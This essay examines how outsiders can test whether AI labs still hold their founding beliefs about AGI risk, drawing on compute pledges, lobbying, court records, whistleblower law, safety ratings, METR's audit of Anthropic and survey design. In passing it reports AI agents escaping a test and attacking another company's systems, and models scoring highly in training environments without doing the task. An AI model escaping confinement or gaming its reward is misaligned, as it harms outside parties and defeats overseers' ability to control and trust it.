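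### Computing power, staff and job advertisements

Computing power is the resource AI researchers compete for most, so how a lab divides it should show the lab's priorities. But labs seldom publish that division, and a vague promise makes it hard to tell whether a lab has kept its word. The best-known case is OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the promised 20% of its computing power. Fortune (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, one of whom said nobody had ever defined how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, or a much smaller share each year that added up to 20%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at 1–2%, which would fall well short on either reading.

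*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recommends that companies' pledges be clearly defined and publicly verifiable. In August 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but without a figure, outsiders can't compare this with the earlier promise.

Outsiders can more easily estimate the number of safety staff from public profiles, but the count depends on what they include as safety work. Someone who stops a chatbot from giving rude answers and someone who studies whether it might deceive its makers may both work in "safety", but only the second job has much to do with the founders' fears about AGI.

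Job advertisements reveal what a lab plans to do, sometimes months before it announces anything. They can also mislead, because a company pays almost nothing to advertise a job and may never fill it. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to oversee its work on catastrophic risks, offering $555,000 a year plus shares. The salary suggested that OpenAI took the job seriously, but by the end of July 2026 the company had passed responsibility for several of those risks to senior staff in other teams. Outsiders who rely on job advertisements should check a year later who got the job and what authority that person has.

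### Published research

Labs choose what to publish, so their safety research is most informative when it embarrasses them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures by a model that staff were using for long tasks. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, and the company suspended access until it had built new tests and monitoring. Around the end of August, according to the newsletter The Signal (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had flagged more than 10% of the environments in which it trained its models by trial and error. Some were badly set up, and in others models could get high scores without doing the task properly.

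A company that didn't care about the danger would have had little reason to volunteer either fact. But a lab may still draw a convenient lesson from its own failure. OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", which was already its policy. Someone more worried might have concluded that staff should not have used the model until better tests existed.

Research on making models obey instructions also improves products, so a long list of safety papers doesn't show that a lab would do such work at a loss.

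### Lobbying

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) asks people to judge the company's policy views by "what we say and do publicly". Its private lobbying is a better test, because it concerns rules that would bind the company and because fewer people are watching. The post supports "strong safety standards" and "public accountability", but OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI dropped its support within weeks of employees expressing disappointment, and endorsed a much stricter bill instead.

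Outsiders often can't tell who is lobbying for whom. OpenAI says that the $25 million Brockman and his wife gave to the political fund Leading the Future was a personal gift, and that the company doesn't direct the fund's activities. But Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group, told Transformer that four entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Leading the Future denies that it or any affiliate has ever received money from OpenAI.

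A company may also oppose a safety bill for respectable reasons. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* contrasts Anthropic's support for government testing of AI with its lobbying against testing and auditing rules proposed in California. The contrast needs explaining, but a company can want audits and still think a particular bill would handle them badly. ControlAI is a campaign group, and it lists contradictions without listing the times a company's lobbying matched its words. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which became law in California.

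Staff donations are better evidence of what some employees believe. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 of their own money, an average of about $31,000 each, to a fund created partly to oppose the network that Brockman, the company's president, was backing. Seven people are a tiny fraction of OpenAI's staff, but many more had complained internally. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits their pressure for Brockman's retreat from the second half of his promised donation. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he told staff that the matter was "so much of a distraction", which sounds more like he was tired of the argument than persuaded by it.

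### Private messages disclosed in court

People write more frankly when they don't expect outsiders to read what they write. Musk's lawsuit made public a private journal in which Brockman wrote, in November 2017, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if OpenAI became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI's tax filing for that year still described OpenAI as having no need for financial return. The journal is therefore good evidence that the commitment to a non-profit was weakening before Musk left.

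Lawyers choose which passages to quote in court filings. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) sets quotations from Musk's court filing beside longer versions of the same passages. The filing quoted Musk as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour, but left out that he was discussing how to turn it into "B-corp or C-corp or something". It also quoted Brockman's conclusion that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". Earlier in the same notes, Sutskever had said his preference was not fixed and he could be happy with a non-profit. OpenAI also chose which longer passages to publish, and one of them has a gap in the middle.

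Private notes can also make a passing thought look like a settled motive. Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a 2017 entry that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The entry shows that he was thinking about money, but he could easily have still been worried about AGI at the same time.

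Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than an interview because lying under oath is a crime. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati now runs a competitor, and she was describing a single model. Still, outsiders probably couldn't have learned about an attempt to avoid a safety review from anything OpenAI published.

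### Who speaks and who stays silent

A resignation usually costs the person a salary and sometimes valuable shares, so it is strong evidence of what that person believes. It is weaker evidence about the lab, because people who leave unhappy are more likely to say publicly why they left. For example, if 100 people leave a lab and ten of them think it is reckless, and five of those ten speak publicly but only five of the other 90 do, half of the public accounts will describe a reckless lab.

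Former employees may also have new loyalties. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, who had joined Anthropic since leaving OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), called Altman "a person of low integrity". His new job gave him a stake in OpenAI's reputation, but he may have joined Anthropic because he had already lost trust in OpenAI's leaders.

Employees who own shares in a lab have a reason to avoid alarming the public, since alarm might lower the value of their shares or lead to the loss of their jobs. A warning from a current employee therefore deserves more weight than the same person's praise. Many employees say nothing publicly, and until 2024 some former OpenAI staff were bound by agreements to stay silent.

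In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo's refusal was an unusually costly signal because it put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

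Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Days later Vox published leaked documents that he and other senior executives had signed. Gizmodo took this as a sign that he did know, though executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of them from the ban on criticising the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). People who left before then may have kept quiet because of these terms, so their silence is weak evidence of whether they were content.

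In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that bar staff from criticising them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

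### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53 has partly filled that gap since January 2026. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

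The law's main weakness is that it covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who came across a danger while working on a product might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had wanted.

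Elsewhere in the United States, whistleblower protection still depends mostly on older laws, and the federal bills that Sayidali and colleagues discussed in August 2026 had not passed. The European Union's existing whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These protections may help regulators more than the public. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a journalist, and the attorney general will publish only anonymous summaries of employees' reports, starting in 2027. Even a dismissal that becomes public can be hard to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell which account is true.

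### How to test whether a lab still holds a belief

An outsider can avoid some of these traps by working in a fixed order:

1. Name the belief and the people who are supposed to hold it. "Anthropic cares about safety" is too vague to test. "Anthropic's leaders think AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous enough to justify losing time to competitors" is specific enough.
2. Write down what should happen if they hold the belief and what should happen if they don't, preferably with rough probabilities, before looking at the evidence. Otherwise almost any outcome can seem to fit.
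3. Look for decisions in which acting on the belief would have cost the lab money or time. Include the occasions when it chose the cheaper option, and count events with the same cause as one piece of evidence.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which makes the coming year a good test. If its leaders hold the belief in the first step, outsiders should see them delay at least one important model or training run before an accident forces them to, and accept some loss of revenue or position as a result. If they don't, outsiders should see only short delays after incidents, with the release schedule otherwise kept. Further risk reports would be very weak evidence either way, because Anthropic's policy already requires them.

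## What do surveys, audits and safety ratings reveal about a lab's culture?

Asking a lab's staff what they believe gives more direct evidence than watching the lab's public behaviour. Other dangerous industries have questioned their staff this way for decades, but hardly anyone has tried it at an AI lab. Published ratings of labs mostly grade documents. The deepest outside study so far, which the evaluator METR carried out at Anthropic in 2026, examined the pace of research, not what the researchers thought of its dangers.

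Other industries measure safety culture, the shared habits and norms that shape how an organisation treats risk when rules do not settle what to do. This overlaps only partly with a founding belief that AGI is dangerous. Workers at a chemical plant can reliably report leaking valves without holding any views on human extinction, and researchers who fear AGI can still be careless about the security of a test server.

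### How nuclear plants assess their culture

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The agency's guidance for nuclear plants now combines five methods: questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and document review. Questionnaires reach the whole workforce and let assessors compare departments and years, but they only cover problems that their writers thought to ask about. Interviews and focus groups bring out people's reasons. Assessors also observe meetings and shift handovers, and read incident reports to see how long the plant took to fix problems that staff had reported.

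The agency borrowed Schein's three levels of culture, so assessors also look for assumptions that staff don't mention because they take them for granted. Assessors often learn most when two methods disagree. If nearly everyone agrees in a questionnaire that they could stop work over a safety concern, but the records show that nobody ever has, the assessors know to ask about that discrepancy next.

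Nuclear plants do many of their own culture assessments, often with help from staff at other plants. In the United States, an industry body that utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident also sends in teams and keeps its ratings confidential. The regulator expects the worst-performing plants to bring in outside assessors. The public therefore sees little of the detail here too, but the regulator can inspect any plant and shut it down. At AI labs, the people who assess culture come at the lab's invitation.

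### How well the scores predict accidents

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to test a safety culture questionnaire against, so researchers use lesser problems, such as unplanned shutdowns. In 2014 Stephanie Morrow and two colleagues published a study of nearly 2,900 workers at 63 American nuclear sites. Sites with better culture scores tended to have better safety records at the time, and to some extent a year later. The strength of the link depended a good deal on which part of the culture and which kind of safety record the researchers compared.

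People also answer safety surveys differently when they have just seen an accident. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled studies from many industries and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety scores better than the scores predicted later injuries. Staff surveyed at OpenAI soon after its AI agents escaped in July 2026 would probably have expressed a lot of concern, whatever the company's habits had been before.

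An accurate survey may still change nothing. In late 2004, the manager of BP's Texas City refinery commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 workers. The consultants reported in January 2005 that many workers feared being killed on the job, and two months later an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people.

Good ratings can also hide a serious problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio that its regulator considered a good performer, found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the cooling water. Managers had put off inspecting the lid partly to keep the plant running.

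### Ratings that grade documents

No comparable record exists for AI labs. The nearest thing is a pair of ratings that touch on culture among many other subjects.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. On risk culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of chief risk officer.

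A low score for risk culture may mean that the company has a bad one, or that the people who drafted its framework focused on dangerous capabilities and left culture out. A company could improve its score just by adding a page on the subject, because the researchers checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what a company does.

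The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) draws on more kinds of evidence. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that, of the nine companies graded, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

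The Future of Life Institute's grades for governance and accountability come closest to measuring culture. The best grade was a B, while two companies got some kind of C, two some kind of D, and four failed. In the institute's 2025 indicators, this area covered a company's legal structure, whether it published its whistleblowing policy, the quality of that policy, and how it had treated people who spoke up. For the winter 2025 edition, some of the information came from a questionnaire that asked companies about their whistleblowing policies (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

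An earlier edition, from July 2025, found that OpenAI was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full, and that it had done so only after reporters exposed its restrictive exit agreements. OpenAI also had the best-known record of silencing people who left, which shows how far a policy can be from what staff experience.

Anthropic came first in both ratings, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both sets of reviewers read many of the same published policies. The institute, which also campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, chose what its outside reviewers would grade.

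Nobody has yet shown that either rating predicts accidents. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company's systems in the same month that the index ranked OpenAI second. One incident proves little, and a company that tests its models less may have failures that nobody notices.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had much better access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work. The data included scores for unreleased models, according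 to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more than it had expected.

When METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research, most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that about 80% of the increase was due to AI. Anthropic's staff had not reached a shared view on AI's contribution.

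The study also shows that staff can be unreliable judges of their own work. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The answers may have been honest but still a poor guide to the company's progress, because a person's tasks can speed up twelvefold while the company still waits for computing power and for experiments to finish.

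METR's most useful finding about culture was a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa recounts. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had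 already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two. But it omitted the doubts that staff had written down for one another, and anyone who compared only published documents would not have known about them. The stated belief therefore differed from the held one, on a subject that matters to investors and regulators. However, this is only one sentence, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish the criticism.

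Readers can't check most of METR's other conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which ones depended on redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

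Deeper access may therefore leave less to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another METR review published just over two weeks earlier, had no redactions and was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic also had the right to veto that review. A veto is worse for readers than a redaction because they may never learn that a review existed.

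### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October while METR was still working on its assessment, announces that the company has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it for money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people moved into Anthropic's offices.

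Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw.

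Gyges was writing in September, before METR criticised the August risk report. That criticism counts against the idea that METR would go easy on its friends, but the redactions show that the point about authority still stands. The social ties also create a subtler problem for a study of culture, because people who have long shared a lab's assumptions about AGI may not notice them.

### What an audit of culture would involve

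The fullest proposal for better audits comes from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former adviser on readiness for AGI, and his colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). They want auditors to examine whole companies as well as models, because a model can do harm inside a lab before its release, and because the people who decide what is safe are part of the risk.

Auditors would interview staff and see governance records, training processes and how computing power is divided. With that access, an auditor in 2023 could have checked whether OpenAI's Superalignment team was getting the 20% of computing power it had been promised. Fast-changing systems would need continuous monitoring. Safety culture changes more slowly, so it would get a deep assessment at intervals. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company's board would get the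 full report, so directors would have the same information as managers, but the public might see only a redacted version.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading labs, requires auditors to see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to achieve the third or fourth level. METR's autumn work had some features of the second, though it covered one question instead of the whole company.

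The proposal gives much more detail about auditors' access and independence than about how they should judge a lab's culture. Nuclear assessors look for an agreed list of traits, such as staff being able to raise concerns without fear. AI auditors would first need to agree on a similar list, or two of them could interview the same people and reach opposite conclusions.

### Surveys over time and by joining date

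An anonymous survey would cost less than an audit. It could also reach every employee, whereas the Silicon Valley and earnings-call studies of company culture relied on chief executives and other senior managers. It would be most useful if an outside body repeated it every year and grouped the answers by when people had joined. At OpenAI, for example, it could compare people who joined before ChatGPT's release, between the release and the 2024 departures, and after those departures.

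A single survey could show whether newer staff were less worried about AGI, but not why. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people who joined a lab in a given year are worried about AGI, and a year later 45% of those still there are. Their colleagues may have persuaded some of them. But the figure would also be 45% if nobody had changed their mind and 33 of the 70 unworried people had left, leaving 30 worried people out of 67. To distinguish between these explanations, the survey would have to follow the same people from year to year, using codes that the employer could not link to their names.

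Anthropic's survey of its staff about what its models can do shows how easily such surveys can go wrong. METR (2026) found that the survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, had too few respondents, badly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. The report also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. METR already had reason to distrust such surveys because, in an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

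### Reading what employees write

Researchers can also study culture without surveys. In a 2018 paper, Sameer Srivastava, Amir Goldberg and two colleagues analysed 10.24 million internal emails from a medium-sized technology company. They measured how closely each person's writing style matched that of the people they wrote to, and how this changed over time. Newcomers who adapted quickly were less likely to lose their jobs. People who had fitted in but whose style then began to diverge were more likely to resign.

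At an AI lab, the same method could show whether the safety researchers were drifting away from everyone else before they started to leave. But a sceptic who understands the lab's culture well could write like a believer. In a later study with Richard Lu and Jennifer Chatman, Srivastava and Goldberg combined emails with surveys and found that the people who wrote most like their colleagues were those who saw the culture as their colleagues did, while people whose own values matched the company's were more likely to stay.

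Researchers can study employee reviews on Glassdoor without a lab's permission. Goldberg, Srivastava and Matthew Corritore used them in 2020 to study how much employees at nearly 500 companies disagreed about their company's culture. Reviews are less promising for a question about AGI, because people mostly write about pay, managers and hours, and a young lab has few reviewers. Internal messages are richer, but searching them would alarm staff, and OpenAI's employees have already seen colleagues' private notes read out in court. People also write differently when they know someone is reading their messages.

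### Separating "near" from "dangerous"

A survey about founding beliefs should avoid the word AGI, since staff who disagree about what it means would be answering different questions. It should also ask separately whether powerful AI is near and whether it is dangerous. Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade combines the two. In general,

chance of catastrophe by a date ≥ chance that powerful AI arrives in time × chance that it then causes a catastrophe by that date

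Someone who thinks powerful AI is 90% likely to arrive in time and 10% likely to be catastrophic if it does gets 9% from this product. Someone who thinks it is 20% likely to arrive and 45% likely to be catastrophic also gets 9%, despite being much less confident that AGI is near and much more frightened of it.

A short questionnaire could separate these beliefs and connect them to conduct:

| Question | What it measures |
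|---|---|
| How likely is it that, by the end of 2029, AI will do almost all computer-based work at least as well as skilled people? | Belief that AGI is near |
| Suppose such AI exists. How likely is it that people permanently lose control of it within the next ten years? | Belief that AGI is dangerous |
| A new model fails an important safety test, and a rival is two months behind. How many weeks' delay would you support? | What the belief is worth to the respondent |
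| How many weeks would this company actually delay? | Trust that the company acts on it |
| What would a typical colleague answer to the second question? | What people think they are supposed to believe |

Asking staff to guess their colleagues' answers could detect a belief that survives mainly as a social norm. If staff put the risk at 10% on average but thought their colleagues would say 30%, many of them would be keeping their doubts to themselves. Putting the same questions to AI researchers outside the lab would show whether the staff's views were unusual.

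Surveys can use a coin toss to protect people answering a yes-or-no question that could get them into trouble, such as whether they have kept quiet about a danger. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails, so no single "yes" incriminates anybody. If *p* is the true share who have kept quiet, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.5 + 0.5*p*, so if 65% answer "yes", the estimate of *p* is 30%. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, compared with 4.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

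### Coached answers and installed cultures

Using a coin flip to hide individual answers doesn't protect a survey from coaching. A company that knows the questions can remind everyone of the right answers the week before, a temptation nuclear plant operators also face before an inspection. At a lab, coaching may also be hard to distinguish from teaching. Dario Amodei's regular talks to Anthropic's staff about AI's risks are how a founder passes on sincere beliefs, but they also teach people what to say in a survey. Assessors can make coaching harder by keeping some questions secret, and by asking about specific events, such as the last time somebody delayed a launch, and checking the answers against the records. They can also ask former employees, though people who left may have been unhappier than those who stayed.

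Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue from past disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety emerges from a whole system of people, incentives and technology, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. They warn against "symbolic compliance", in which a company goes through the motions of managing risk, and are sceptical of audits that look only at models. By this reasoning, a lab can't install a safety culture as it would a content filter. It could add a training course, a hotline and an annual survey, and change very little if it kept promoting whoever shipped fastest.

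Assessors can reasonably reply that they are only measuring a culture and not trying to create one, and that they can look for things Kroll and colleagues themselves suggest, such as senior safety posts, rewards for habitual critics and honest self-examination after near misses. But once a score affects a lab's reputation, its managers have a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest.

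Kroll and colleagues would also object to asking about AGI, because they think fear of hypothetical systems distracts people from the hazards of existing ones. A survey can test part of this by checking whether staff who worry more about losing control of AI also report more everyday faults. If they do, the worry probably helps with ordinary safety. If they report fewer, Kroll and colleagues may be right, and a lab could keep its founders' fear of AGI while getting worse at preventing accidents.
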